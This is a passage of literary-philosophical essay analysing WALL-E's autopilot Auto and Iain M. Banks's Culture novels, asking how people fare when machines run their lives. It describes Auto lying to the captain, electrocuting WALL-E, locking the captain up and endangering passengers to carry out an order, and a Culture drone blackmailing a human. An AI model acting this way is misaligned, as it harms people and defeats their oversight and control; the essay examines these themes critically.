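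Auto bears the captain no ill will. It calls him "sir", has kept thousands of people alive, and gains nothing from staying in space. But its order to "take control of everything" sets no limit on how it may do so. Auto electrocutes WALL-E, drops him and EVE down a rubbish chute, and locks the captain in his quarters. Later it tilts the ship so steeply that the passengers slide down the deck and a loose monorail car almost crushes them. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, which were still guarding people from harm, Auto endangers people to carry out an order meant to protect them.

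WALL-E is also obeying an outdated order, stacking cubes of rubbish centuries after the company abandoned the clean-up. Stanton said in a CinemaBlend interview, *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, that the film grew from the idea of a last robot on Earth that "didn't know it could stop". WALL-E's obedience does no harm, because the extra cubes hurt nobody and he will leave his work for other interests he has acquired, whereas Auto has no other interests and controls a starship.

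To free himself, the captain rewires a console and lures Auto down with a projected picture of the plant. The switch that returns the ship to manual control is on Auto itself, too high to reach from a chair or the floor, so he has to stand up to press it, possibly for the first time in his life. Buy n Large gave Auto a labelled off switch, whereas Sledge designed the humanoids so that nobody, including him, could change their rule. But for most of seven centuries the switch was useless, because the captains didn't know they had a reason to press it, and the later ones could hardly have stood up to do so.

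### Whether the passengers earn their recovery

Stanton shows the passengers beginning to act for themselves. While the ship is tilting, John and Mary let go of their chairs to catch sliding toddlers, and passengers and robots pass the plant along to EVE. On Earth, people walk out of the ship on shaky legs, and the captain, who expects to harvest pizza, teaches children to farm. Many people remember only the chairs. Jacob Sullum, in *Flatness of fatness*, recalls humans with the proportions of "blubbery marine mammals" on levitating gurneys, and AI-risk papers that mention the film tend to leave out the later scenes too.

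After a test screening, Stanton felt that half the audience thought the humans would soon die out. Jim Capobianco, who directed the closing credits, explained in Art of the Title's *WALL·E* that their main goal was to show that the humans would survive. In the credits, the humans make fire, dig irrigation channels, farm and build, while the style of the pictures changes from cave painting to Greek pottery and eventually to something like Van Gogh. The animator Alexander Woo added that the team stopped short of the industrial revolution because they didn't want the new civilisation to repeat the mistakes of the old. MediaCommons' *WALL-E and Utopia* points out that the settlers also have WALL-E and EVE to help them. They still rely on machines, but they now work beside them and learn how things are done.

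The physical recovery is too easy, because the captain wins a wrestling match though he has never exercised. Stanton based the passengers' weakness on what an adviser to NASA told him about bone loss in space. He told CinemaBlend that it is a form of osteoporosis and "You won't get it back." Real astronauts follow a strenuous exercise regime just to hold off the loss of muscle and bone, according to Discover's *WALL-E’s Right*.

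The science is also muddled. Passengers fall out of their chairs and splash in a pool, so the ship must have something like gravity. Stanton's other explanation was neoteny, which he described as nature not growing parts that nobody uses. A few seasons of farming wouldn't reverse a hereditary change. But if the change came from never standing up, children born on Earth could grow up strong even if their parents never did, and the ending would be believable over a generation or two.

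The settlers are more likely to survive than their weak bones suggest. When Forster's Machine stopped, people lost their air, food and light. The *Axiom* lands with its robots and computer still working, so the settlers can presumably eat even if their first crops fail. The captain is still taking a gamble, because his only evidence that Earth can feed thousands of people is one seedling, and he doesn't send a second probe to check.

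He also doesn't ask anyone. When he activates the detector, the hover chairs carry all the passengers to the deck, some straight from their beds, and they get ten seconds' warning before the ship jumps to Earth. Unlike him, they haven't seen EVE's pictures of the wasteland. Control of the ship has passed from a machine to one likeable man.

Some passengers might reasonably have voted to stay. Jon Negroni's *The Humans of ‘WALL-E’ Were Probably Better Off Without Him* (2015) argues that life on the *Axiom* had made people kind and polite, when one might expect it to have spoiled them, and asks whether WALL-E did them any good. Negroni is right about their kindness, since they will risk themselves for other people's babies. But their good manners don't justify hiding from them that they could go home. The captain should have asked them first, but he left them with more choices. They can now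 try farming, which was impossible under Auto, and anyone who hates it can still live on the landed ship.

### Big babies

Stanton first imagined the passengers as blobs of Jell-O who had forgotten they were human. According to a DVD documentary described in *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in feminist fat studies, the film-makers found these "Gels" hard to relate to. They added ears, noses, legs and stubby fingers until they had something "like a baby".

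Stanton told the Christian magazine WORLD that he had imagined people with every need met and "nothing but a perpetual vacation" to fill their time, whose relationships had all become indirect. He portrayed them as big babies because they had no reason to grow up, and he denied that he was commenting on obesity. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’*, he compared the passengers' first steps to an infant becoming a toddler, which let him show humanity starting over.

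Stanton also disclaimed an environmental message. In Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008), he explained that he had started with a robot janitor and worked backwards. The robot needed rubbish to clean up, and people buying too much would explain the rubbish. He thought this suited his theme because people buy things to distract themselves from living. Gammie (2025), in *A Labor of Love*, reads the film as a Christian story about love and work, but accepts that most of the public sees it as an attack on consumerism.

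Stanton's own complaint is close to Forster's. The *Axiom*'s screens, like Vashti's blue plate, let people talk all day without really meeting. John and Mary fall in love after Mary turns off his screen and their hands touch by accident, and the scene doesn't depend on their weight.

### Fat bodies and lost control

Audiences still saw the film's humans as fat. In *Fat-E*, published in Slate when the film came out in 2008, Daniel Engber complained that WALL-E equates obesity with the ruin of the planet. He thought the comparison relied on a myth that fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. He argued that as much as 80 percent of the variation in body weight comes from genes, so habits matter much less than the film implies. He also pointed out that obesity is most common among the poorest Americans, who consume less than the thin and rich. He ended by imagining a fat woman walking out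 of the cinema while the rest of the audience stares at her.

Grist, an environmental magazine, replied that Engber had misread the genetics. The 80 percent applies to people living in the same environment, and genes can't explain why obesity rose so fast within a few decades. Grist is right about this. If a farmer sows mixed seed in one field, most of the difference in height between the plants may come from the seed, but richer soil would still make them all taller. Everyone on the *Axiom* has the same kind of chair and cups, so genes could explain nearly all the differences among the passengers but hardly any of the difference between them and their ancestors.

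That answers Engber's statistics but not his main objection. Even if a food company makes people fat, their fatness doesn't show that they are stupid or greedy, and using it as shorthand for those things is unfair to people in the audience. Stanton could reply that his passengers are victims, born into chairs that Buy n Large built. *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* notes how well this fits the scholarly view that surroundings make people fat. But it compares the result to New York's attempt to ban large sodas, which it describes as an effort to save fat people from themselves. Even if the passengers are seen as victims, their fatness is still a sign that something has gone wrong.

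To separate the passengers' physical decline from their loss of control, suppose a daily pill kept them fit and nothing else changed. John would get up after his fall, but Auto would still lie to the captain, and a dead executive's order, A113, would still determine where everyone lived. The case against the *Axiom* would be nearly as strong, though many viewers would envy the passengers until they learned of the order.

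Suppose the passengers had the same bodies but knew about the order, could cancel it, and voted every few years to stay in space. They would look the same as they do in the film. A critic could still dislike the screens and the cups, and blame the passengers for leaving their rubbish to a robot, but it would be hard to call them captives.

Most of the good reasons for pitying the passengers concern control and attention, but a viewer sees their bodies first. The bodies fill the screen as soon as WALL-E reaches the passenger decks, and most viewers have probably made up their minds by the time the captain hears about A113, much later. The bodies provoke some disgust, though the round faces and stubby fingers also make the passengers easy to like. But these features make it seem obvious that the passengers need to grow up, before anyone has given a reason.

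The passengers' weakness matters to the plot because the captain has to stand to reach the autopilot's switch, but he has to stand only because of where Buy n Large put it. A captain who could never stand would have been just as fit to command the ship, but would have needed a lower switch.

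## The Culture: how a society run by Minds is arranged

A Mind runs each ship in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Unlike the *Axiom*, these ships have no captain who could take back control. In Conyers's *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), Banks said that a human giving orders to a Mind would be as comical as a flea bossing a person about. Minds also run most of the artificial worlds where people live.

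Seven or eight humanoid species, none of them from Earth, founded the Culture with their AIs about nine thousand years ago. It now has some thirty trillion people, thinly scattered across the galaxy, and no capital city or money. The fullest description of how it works is *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that Banks's friend Ken MacLeod posted on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. The essay is especially useful because the novels rarely spend long inside the Culture. Banks told Conyers that trillions of people having a brilliant time would be boring to read about, so he set most of his stories at the Culture's edges, where things go wrong.

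### What the Minds run

Banks writes that a Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body, and that the rest of the ship is life support and transport. The largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of people. Each holds everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do. In *Surface Detail* (2010), Banks writes that any one of them could rebuild the whole Culture from scratch. Forster's people had only one Machine, so its failure destroyed their civilization, but the Culture could lose a thousand ships and the remaining ones could still rebuild it. Because the Minds would do the rebuilding, the extra ships protect people from a breakdown without making them any better at managing by themselves.

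Most people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star as a planet does. Each ring spins roughly once a day, which produces both gravity and night. The land on the inner surface usually looks rural or even wild. The factories are underground, and fast transport runs through the vacuum on the outside.

An Orbital's controlling intelligence, often a Mind, usually lives in the Hub, which floats at the centre of the ring. It helps to run the transport, factories and maintenance, directs arriving ships, connects calls and answers questions. The Hub in *Look to Windward* (2000) could in theory do all this while talking separately to every inhabitant. When Vashti complained about her music in *The Machine Stops*, the committee wouldn't tell her whether anyone else had noticed a fault. This Hub would have heard everyone's complaints and could have compared them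 within moments.

People do none of this work unless they want to. Banks admits in the essay that starships need neither the humans on board nor the drones, which are robots with roughly human intelligence and the same rights as people. He ranks both "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". In 2011 he told Conyers that Minds generally see humans this way, but that people give the Minds a reason to live and something to do.

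### Machines too simple to suffer

The comfort of Wells's Eloi originally depended on an underclass, and a society full of conscious machines could easily have one too. If the robot that cleaned the drains hated its work, the Culture would be living off slaves. Banks avoids this by supposing that machines well below the level of consciousness can do any menial job. The Culture's AIs would regard a computer that ran a factory as a glorified calculator, and Banks says that using it would no more exploit it than eating fruit exploits the insect that pollinated the tree. He told Roberts (2014) that such machines can't suffer and don't get bored or frustrated. Humans and drones who enjoy supervising them may do so, and the Culture can adjust the amount of this work to suit demand.

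Banks asserts, more than he argues, that no job needs a conscious worker. The claim is easy to believe about maintaining drains, but a robot that nursed a dying woman well might have to understand a good deal about her, and nobody knows how much a machine can understand without feeling anything. If some jobs did need a conscious worker, the Culture would have to find volunteers.

The Minds are certainly conscious, so Banks needs a different answer for them. Roughly, they like the work, it takes up little of their attention, and they can stop. Some ships wander off and become what the Culture calls Eccentrics, and in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) a drone has spent centuries in a desert making sand sculptures. The Hub Mind in *Look to Windward* ends its own life, though *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, points out that it first makes sure a successor will look after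 its Orbital. The billions of people who depended on that Mind were lucky that it was considerate.

### Bodies under their owners' control

People in Banks's Culture usually live for three and a half to four centuries. They grow up at a roughly normal pace, stay physically in their mid-twenties for three hundred years, then age and die. Death is optional, and some people choose biological immortality, have their personalities copied into machines, or go into storage in the hope of waking in more interesting times. Most don't, because people in the Culture see death as giving shape to life. By custom, each person, including those born male, gives birth to one child, so new people keep arriving, as they never did in Diaspar.

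Almost everyone inherits thousands of genetic alterations. They can switch off pain, recover from wounds that would kill people without them, and change sex at will over about a year. Their drug glands release mood-altering chemicals on command, without side effects or addiction. Not everyone has or uses all of these abilities. Banks told Roberts that switching off pain is a bit like ignoring a red warning light in a car, because something still needs mending.

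The glands do much the same job as Huxley's *soma*, but users choose their own dose. In the World State, officials hand out the drug and the police spray it at crowds. Nobody in the Culture can use other people's glands to calm a crowd, at least in the essay. Children get the glands before they are old enough to agree to them, but a woman who disapproves of drugs can leave hers unused for four hundred years, whereas an Epsilon can't undo the effects of being deprived of oxygen as an embryo.

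Banks also thinks these powers let a society check on itself. If women had worse lives than men, people would gradually turn into men, and everybody would see from the lopsided numbers that something was wrong. If most citizens spent most of their time drugged, the Culture would know that ordinary life had become too dull and would, he hopes, improve it. This is ingenious, but the signal only helps if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Mustapha Mond had the same kind of evidence when people in Ireland took more *soma* after their working day shrank, and he concluded that they should have less free time. People who can cheer themselves up at will may also never complain.

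### Votes, manners and slap-drones

Anyone in the Culture may call a vote on anything at any time. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote, and anyone who can reasonably claim to be affected by a local matter may vote on it. A Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out the result. Humans have little executive power and act mostly as go-betweens, generally taking turns. Banks says that one of the few rules the Culture follows at all strictly is that the more a person wants power, the less of it they should have.

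In *Look to Windward*, an enthusiast wanted to run cable cars across part of an Orbital that was meant to be wilderness. The Hub disapproved and wouldn't build them, but it supplied manufacturing capacity and design time and left the enthusiast to find volunteers. Opponents formed a society and started undoing the work. A long series of votes followed, including votes on who could vote, and the electorate grew from the neighbourhood to the whole Orbital. In the end the enthusiast was allowed to finish the line but had to promise not to build another one elsewhere. The dispute was petty, but it is rather reassuring that the residents could vote on it, since the passengers of the *Axiom* in *WALL-E* never got a vote, even from the captain who freed them.

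Voters have less say on a ship, because the ship is the Mind's own body. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest making a detour to watch a supernova or enlarging the parkland on board. Voters on an Orbital also rely on a machine, the Hub, to carry out their decisions, and Banks doesn't explain what would happen if it refused.

Elsewhere in the essay, Banks sets a higher standard. He defends economic planning but says that real planned economies always lacked the constant and decisive participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals and in designing and carrying out the plans. Culture citizens can choose goals, but machines do most of the designing and carrying out. Banks says the Culture has gone beyond planning because it has so much of everything that its economy hardly needs a separate name. That may mean citizens don't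 need to plan, but it doesn't give them the participation he thought vital.

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them much as they would in a village. If someone behaves badly, others stop talking to her or inviting her to parties, and she may find sarcastic anonymous stories about herself on the information network. Theft has little point when anyone can get another of almost anything. People who crave power can rule an empire in an elaborate game, usually in virtual reality. If a parent mistreats a child, including by denying her an education, people close to the family can hold a small vote and supervise the child's upbringing, usually with help from a Mind.

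Murder is the worst crime in the Culture. The murderer is offered treatment and given a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Milder versions deal with people who are violent but haven't killed. This is gentler than prison, because the murderer keeps his home, his glands and any friends who stay, though the drone could follow him for three centuries. He may refuse the treatment but surely not the drone, so Banks can't be quite right that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Even so, the slap-drone restricts only a person who has already killed, while Williamson's humanoids restrict everybody in case of accidents.

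### Leaving the Culture

People who dislike life in the Culture can leave. The galaxy has plenty of other civilisations where they can live and find things to do, whereas nearly everyone in "The Machine Stops" believes that leaving means death. But those who leave lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. It will also follow someone who takes a private starship to a backward planet in the hope of setting himself up as a god.

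These conditions mainly protect other people, since one Culture citizen with a few of its devices could probably conquer a medieval kingdom. They are harder to defend when someone only wants to live quietly on a poorer world and would have to give up medicine that could save her life there. In Banks's novella "The State of the Art" (1989), Linter leaves his ship's crew to live on Earth in the 1970s and is murdered there.

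Groups can leave on better terms. The Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire. The minority became the Peace faction and declared itself neutral. After the war many of its people stayed outside, because the majority wouldn't promise never to use force again. The faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Its members could follow their consciences without giving up their comforts, because whole ships and habitats left together, with their machinery.

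They also left with their Minds, so they were as dependent after the split as before it. Someone can leave over the Idiran War and still have a Hub to look after her, but if she objects to Hubs themselves, she has to do without nearly everything they provide. Banks doesn't describe anything in between, such as an Orbital that people run themselves with the Culture's tools, though nothing in the essay rules it out.

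### Why Banks expected it to last

Banks thinks space makes empires hard to maintain. On a planet, a government can surround a rebel province and starve it. A ship or habitat in space has to be nearly self-sufficient, so a distant government has little to withhold. It can still destroy the rebels, but then it loses whatever they might have produced. Banks also reckons that a government that kills a hundred rebels will face two or three hundred more by the end of the day. He assumes that repressive governments had won before the Culture's founders succeeded, but thinks such governments have to win every time, while their opponents need to win only once. That holds only if the opponents' victory is permanent, because a free society can also be conquered and would then have to start again.

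Inside each ship, people who rely on the same air supply would learn to cooperate. Banks calls the combination "socialism within, anarchy without". The *Axiom* fits this argument poorly, because it was also a self-sufficient ship beyond the reach of any government, and its passengers remained customers for seven centuries. A bigger problem is that the argument depends on people needing each other. The Culture's early crews did, but by the time of the novels the ships can run well without a crew, so if the Minds still share, it must be because of their character.

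Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all its history. They allow a lot of variety, but they make every new one want to live, experience and understand things, and enjoy its own thoughts. Banks argues that such a being would never fill the universe with copies of itself, because it would have nothing left to find out and would be bored. This is a fair reason to think the Minds would keep the galaxy interesting, but a much weaker reason to think they would look after people, because someone can love variety and still harm the creatures that provide it, as a beetle collector does.

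Human beings might also ruin the Culture by taking it for granted. Their lifelong education includes regular reminders that easy living isn't natural, that earlier people worked for it, and that others who deserve it just as much are still suffering elsewhere. Banks thought the Culture would become decadent without these reminders, and that its citizens also needed Contact's good works to make them feel useful at second hand. Diaspar's founders kept their city stable with a false history and a fear of the outside, whereas the Culture teaches its citizens about the outside and lets them go there. At times as many as a tenth of them are travelling in space.

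Banks expected the arrangement to last for thousands of generations, though not for ever. Advanced civilisations in his novels can Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for a state of pure energy. He told Roberts that the Culture had put this off because it would be selfish to go while there was still good to do. In GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, he said the Culture would have to go eventually, and that its final triumph would be to leave others like itself behind. According to Hachette's *Iain M Banks talks to The View From Here* (2010), he expected it to fade away gradually rather than collapse.

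### What the design takes for granted

The Culture's ships run on the Energy Grid, which lies between this universe and its neighbours and in practice never runs out. Banks writes that he made the Grid up and has no idea what it is. He also calculates that the matter in one planet the size of Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface and room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, more than twice the population of the entire Culture. He admits that no real material may be strong enough to build an Orbital.

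Unlimited energy makes the Culture's politics easier, as well as meeting people's material needs. Banks told The Courier that having money is a sign of poverty in the Culture, because people with enough of everything don't need it. They also don't need to vote on who goes without. The quarrel over the cable cars was about the look of a wilderness. If the pylons had used steel that somebody else wanted for a hospital, the losers might have been less willing to accept the result, and the Hub would have had to refuse someone something more important than a view.

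Even more depends on the Minds being kind. The New Atlantis describes them as "omnipotent and omnibenevolent". "Omnipotent" goes too far, since the plot of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) is about a Mind hiding from the enemy. Banks told The Courier that the computers are more like Greek gods, powerful and capricious, and that they enjoy playing with humans' lives. But hardly any of them wish people harm. He allows for a small number of AIs with personality problems, which may accept redesign, take a more limited role or go into supervised exile. He doesn't say who could hold a rogue Mind to that choice, but presumably only other Minds could.

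If the Minds lost interest in people, citizens could still propose votes, but nobody would carry out the results. They could still disapprove of a Hub's manners and stop inviting it to parties, but the Hub probably wouldn't care. The Culture's institutions are a good way for kind Minds to find out what people want, but they don't make the Minds kind. The best protection Banks offers is that there are many Minds, which can disagree and separate, as they did over the Idiran War. People with a bad Hub might at least hope that a passing ship would take their side, whereas Williamson's humanoids shared one brain, so the people under them had no other machine to appeal to.

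Banks knew he had left a gap here. He told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint", and that he had resisted explaining how it became both so powerful and so decent.

### Banks's secular heaven

In the 1970s Banks invented Zakalwe, the warrior in *Use of Weapons* (1990), and wanted him to fight for the good side, so he created the Culture as a decent society that would employ him. Banks also told Roberts that he found British science fiction too miserable and American science fiction too right-wing. He said the Culture stories were him at his most didactic, and summed up his sympathies as "La Culture: c'est moi". In *Iain M Banks' Universe*, Spufford (2013) sees behind the jokes and enormous guns a serious attempt to imagine what would still make people unhappy once they had everything they needed.

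When the interviewer in Time's *Iain Banks* asked whether the Culture was a utopia and whether he would live there, Banks replied, "Good grief yes, to both!" He called it his "secular heaven" in a CNN interview quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008). When New Humanist suggested that a messy struggle with scarcity and crime is what makes life worthwhile, Banks answered only "No." He gave no argument. Huxley's John would have strongly disagreed with him, but John hadn't shown that anyone else needed the struggle.

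Banks was much less confident that people from Earth could build such a place. He wrote in the essay that the Culture is a fundamentally rational civilisation, and that human history isn't encouraging on that point. He joked that readers might find its people's lack of real greed, stupidity or bigotry as hard to believe as his physics. He told Roberts that humans may be too stupid and aggressive to become like the Culture unless they find and remove the genes for xenophobia, if there are any. In a comment quoted in io9's *Iain M. Banks*, he suggested that inventing true AIs might be enough, provided they turned out to be as benign as his Minds and as interested in people.

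## The Culture: whether its citizens have anything worth doing

The Culture can give its citizens almost anything they ask for, but in *Consider Phlebas* Banks names one desire it can't satisfy from within, "the urge not to feel useless". Both humans and the Culture's conscious machines have this urge. The humans have more reason to worry about being useless, since simple machines clean the drains and a Mind can plan almost anything better than they can.

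The Culture's answer to whether its citizens have anything worth doing is Contact, which finds and studies less advanced societies and, when it thinks the circumstances justify it, changes the course of their history, openly or in secret. A section called Special Circumstances does the dirtiest work. Banks calls this "secular evangelism" and writes that these good works are the Culture's sole justification for its people's easy life.

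Few citizens ever work for Contact. The rest feel useful because of its work, though they contribute nothing to it, not even taxes. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), both quote Banks's passage, and both distrust Contact as a solution.

### Horza's complaint

Banks introduced readers to the Culture through a man who hates it. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, is a shape-changing spy who works for the Idirans but doesn't share their religion. Early in the novel, he visits a captured Culture agent, Perosteck Balveda, and tells her why he sides with them. Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018) quotes the speech, in which he says the Idirans are on the side of "boring, old-fashioned biological life". He tells her, "You're ruled by your machines", and calls her people an evolutionary dead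 end. He expects the Minds to notice one day how wasteful and inefficient humans are.

Horza is largely right about who does the important work. In another line from the novel, quoted in Strange Horizons, Banks writes that the Culture arguably *was* its machines, since they represented it more fundamentally than any human or group of humans did. Horza's prediction looks weaker, because the Minds have kept people around for thousands of years. *Fictional Games and Utopia* (Gualeni, 2021) suggests that they do so because people are unpredictable and existence would be dull without them. Being interesting to the Minds is a kind of usefulness, but few people would choose it as their life's work.

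Horza also complains that nothing in the Culture is serious. He flies on an Idiran ship called *The Hand of God 137*, while the Culture gives its warships joke names. When a stranger tells him enviously how much fun people have there, Horza waits wearily to hear about the drug glands. Heath thinks this lack of seriousness is what really bothers him. Although Horza says that people have surrendered to machines, he wants a culture in which actions have some deeper meaning, and the Idirans, for all their faults, have one.

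The war itself weakens Horza's argument, because it suggests that people who joke about their warships can still take something seriously. Experts had expected the Culture to withdraw in horror after its first heavy losses, but it kept fighting through a war with more than 850 billion casualties. Horza suspects that the Minds were behind this, but the Culture's citizens, humans included, had voted on the war, and a minority refused to take part. The seriousness he admires in the Idirans can also do harm. After rescuing him from the planet Sorpen, they drop fusion bombs on some of its cities.

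But a war for survival would give almost anyone a purpose, so Horza could still say that the Culture's people have nothing serious to do in peacetime.

### Purpose from converting others

Heath agrees with much of this and tries to explain how a society could end up that way. In most societies, he says, people's values fit the work that needs doing. A society under constant military threat celebrates courage, and one with strict working hours prizes punctuality. Once machines solve the practical problems, people's values no longer have to support that work. Heath's example is the slap-drone, which leaves a society with little need for courts.

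Cultures still compete for members, and Heath thinks that when they no longer have to be useful, the most contagious will win. A chain letter spreads this way, though it does nothing for the people who copy it. He also compares the Chinese fleets that reached Africa in the fifteenth century with the European ships that came later. The Chinese found nothing that interested them and went home, but the Europeans stayed because they had brought priests, who saw millions of souls to save.

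Heath thinks Culture citizens want to convert others because they have so little reason to do anything else. A citizen can choose her sex, appearance, skills and how long she lives. People today make their most important choices within limits they didn't choose, such as their talents and the country they were born in. Without such limits, a Culture citizen has no basis for preferring one path to another. Work gives most people a sense of achievement, but Heath thinks hobbies can't replace work, because they are optional and it would make no difference if she stopped.

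Heath sees two common ways out of this. Some people take up a traditional identity, like the suburban American who rediscovers his Celtic ancestors and gives his son an Irish name. Others treat freedom as the thing that matters and try to bring it to everybody else, which is what Contact does. Its agents believe they are helping the good side win, but the side they consider good always shares the Culture's values, so an outsider would see the Culture making copies of itself. Heath compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, and concludes that it exists only to reproduce.

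This conclusion goes too far. Contact's motives don't determine whether the people it helps are better off. A doctor may get her whole sense of purpose from her patients, and they still get better. A society that stops torturing its prisoners has gained something, even if it also becomes more like the Culture. One reader pointed out in a comment on Heath's essay that every society, including the Idirans, tries to spread its ideas, so the comparison with the Borg would fit them all.

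Heath's account exposes a weakness in Contact as a source of meaning. If Contact succeeded everywhere, people whose purpose was to convert others would have nobody left to convert, and the last society to join would gain the Culture's comforts, such as drug glands, without ever having that purpose.

### The Minds as main characters

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about rescuing people, which eventually ends. If preventing suffering is all that gives life meaning, he asks, what happens when there are no victims left? He thinks Banks's remark about justification leaves the Culture in an unstable position. Either its people's lives are good enough to need no justification, or those lives should change. Good works can't justify them, because the Minds could do the same work better and faster.

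Banks may have meant something narrower by "justification". Someone who enjoys a large dinner beside a famine needs to justify it, and sending food is a decent way to do so, but she wouldn't need to if nobody were hungry. Similarly, the Culture may need to justify its comfort only while others suffer. That answers Yudkowsky's point about justification, but it doesn't address the citizens' urge to feel useful, which would probably get worse once nobody needed their help.

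Yudkowsky objects mainly to the Minds themselves. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help to save Narnia from a witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children make little difference. Yudkowsky asks whether people would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around, and he expects that many would. He doesn't rest his case on the Minds' scheming in the novels, which an imagined opponent in his essay dismisses as fictional evidence.

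He also objects to how little people in the Culture develop. They ask a Mind for what they want instead of working out how to get it. They don't seem to become more intelligent with age, and they die after about four hundred years; he suspects the two are connected. He would rather see people grow gradually into Minds themselves and then decide what other beings to create. If human-level people must live beside Minds, he thinks either the Minds should stay out of their affairs or the people should have different emotions, so that being overshadowed doesn't bother them.

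Growing into a Mind may not help as much as Yudkowsky hopes. A commenter on his essay thought the Minds were hardly better off than the humans, since a Mind was only a "celestial truck driver" who tinkered with other people's civilisations out of boredom. Banks's passage supports this, because he writes that the machines feel the same urge. If thirty trillion people became Minds, they would still have only one galaxy's worth of good works to share.

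Another commenter pointed out that somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, leaving everyone else as overshadowed as before. Yudkowsky suggested that time could run at different speeds for different people, so that nobody would have to hurry to keep up. This might work for strangers, but friends living at different speeds would find it hard to spend time together.

A third complained that Yudkowsky was merely listing his own wishes. He replied that he didn't know how to argue about basic preferences except by describing the pictures that prompt them. That is fair, but it means that a reader who doesn't mind the lion in Narnia isn't mistaken.

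### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people with nothing left to do would play games, and considered this an ideal. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry her ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts rules against this because she wants to play golf, which would not exist without them.

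Machines that meet every need also remove every necessary obstacle, so people who want something difficult to do have to invent it. Heath quotes Suits as writing that the important institutions of such a society would be those that foster "sport and other games". On this view, games are more than a substitute for work, because people play them for their own sake but do most work to get something else.

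Suits's idea of a game is broad enough to include someone who builds a house by hand when he could have one for nothing, and a scientist who solves a problem that a computer has already solved. But Suits had a doubt about his ideal. Near the end of the book, Suits imagines that such people might decide their lives were not worth living if they learned that they had only been playing games.

Jernau Morat Gurgeh, the hero of Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), is bored, though he is one of the best game players in the Culture and ought to be happy in Suits's utopia. The novel's opening, published by The Bookseller, describes a mock battle in a desert. Small missiles hit Gurgeh, his suit paralyses him, and a voice tells him he is dead. After somebody pulls him to his feet, he tells his friend Yay, who has been laughing, that "this is for children". According to Fantasy-Faction's *The Player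 of Games by Iain M. Banks*, he wonders whether games can mean anything where people lack nothing and so have nothing to win.

Gurgeh then cheats in a game called Stricken against a talented young woman. A drone persuades him to accept its help in trying for a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has ever achieved. Green Man Review's *Iain M. Banks's The Player of Games* reports that the attempt fails and the drone uses it to blackmail him.

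By Suits's definition, someone who breaks the rules to win has stopped playing. Gurgeh gives up the game because he cares more about being the only person who has done it. In a line from Goodreads' *The Player of Games Quotes*, he says he enjoys winning because "I do have something nobody can copy". The essay *The Player of Games* (2015), which shares the novel's title, interprets his skill as a way to feel special in a society of equals. Games can give everyone in the Culture something to do, but only the best players can get that kind of distinction from them.

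The aftermath of the cheating supports Suits more. Gurgeh is so ashamed that he longs to go back a day and undo his stupid decision. This counts against Heath's view that hobbies are always frivolous at some level, because the drone could hardly have blackmailed Gurgeh over something that he and the other players considered frivolous. No money or job was at stake, but they cared enough about honest play that losing his good name was a serious matter.

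Contact manipulates Gurgeh into travelling to the Empire of Azad, where performance in a vast game decides who gets power and the overall winner becomes emperor. He spends the two-year journey learning to play. When he beats the Emperor as the Culture's agent, the empire collapses. The game has the lasting consequences that Yudkowsky finds missing from the Culture's own games, and Gurgeh is no longer bored.

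The stakes are so high only because Azad is so cruel. Gualeni describes its rulers using sterilisation, starvation and deportation to oppress everyone else. If Gurgeh needs a place like that to feel that his moves matter, it would be better for him to stay bored. Gualeni also sees a more modest value in the games people play in the Culture, which let them feel the discomfort and uncertainty that their society has removed from the rest of life. Yay apparently finds that enough, and she thinks there is something primitive about Gurgeh.

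### Tickets for Ziller's concert

*Look to Windward* has a funnier scene about what people in the Culture still want. Ziller, an exiled alien composer, has written a symphony for the night when the light of two exploding suns reaches an Orbital. According to Schweitzer Online, the suns blew up eight centuries earlier, in the Idiran War. Far more people want to attend the performance than the hall can hold.

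The Culture has no money, so people trade whatever they have for tickets. They invite guests they can't stand to dinner, and even agree to go camping with them. Some offer sex or agree to a pregnancy, and others alter their bodies to please a partner who has a ticket. Eventually they exchange promises of future favours, which one character says sounds remarkably like money. JLW (2016), in *Banks, Iain M., Culture series*, takes the episode as a sign that the Culture has failed to get rid of money completely.

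The trade also shows what people in the Culture can still do for one another. A Mind could presumably supply a perfect recording of the concert, but that would not put anyone in the hall. The things people offer in return, such as company on a camping trip, have value because a particular person provides them. Much of the excitement may be snobbery, since people would probably offer fewer dinners for a seat that anyone could have. Still, their willingness to go camping with someone they dislike in order to hear a symphony shows that they have not lost interest in everything.

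Ziller wonders why he should compose when a Mind could do it. The Hub Mind answers him in a conversation quoted in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*. It says that he gets the feeling of achievement, and that listeners care whether a Mind or one of their own kind wrote the music. When this doesn't satisfy him, it asks him to think like a mountain climber. Some climbers struggle for days to reach a summit and find people picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too if they had only wanted the view. "It is the struggle that they crave", the Mind says, and adds that the picnickers should show good manners by sharing their food and admiring the climb.

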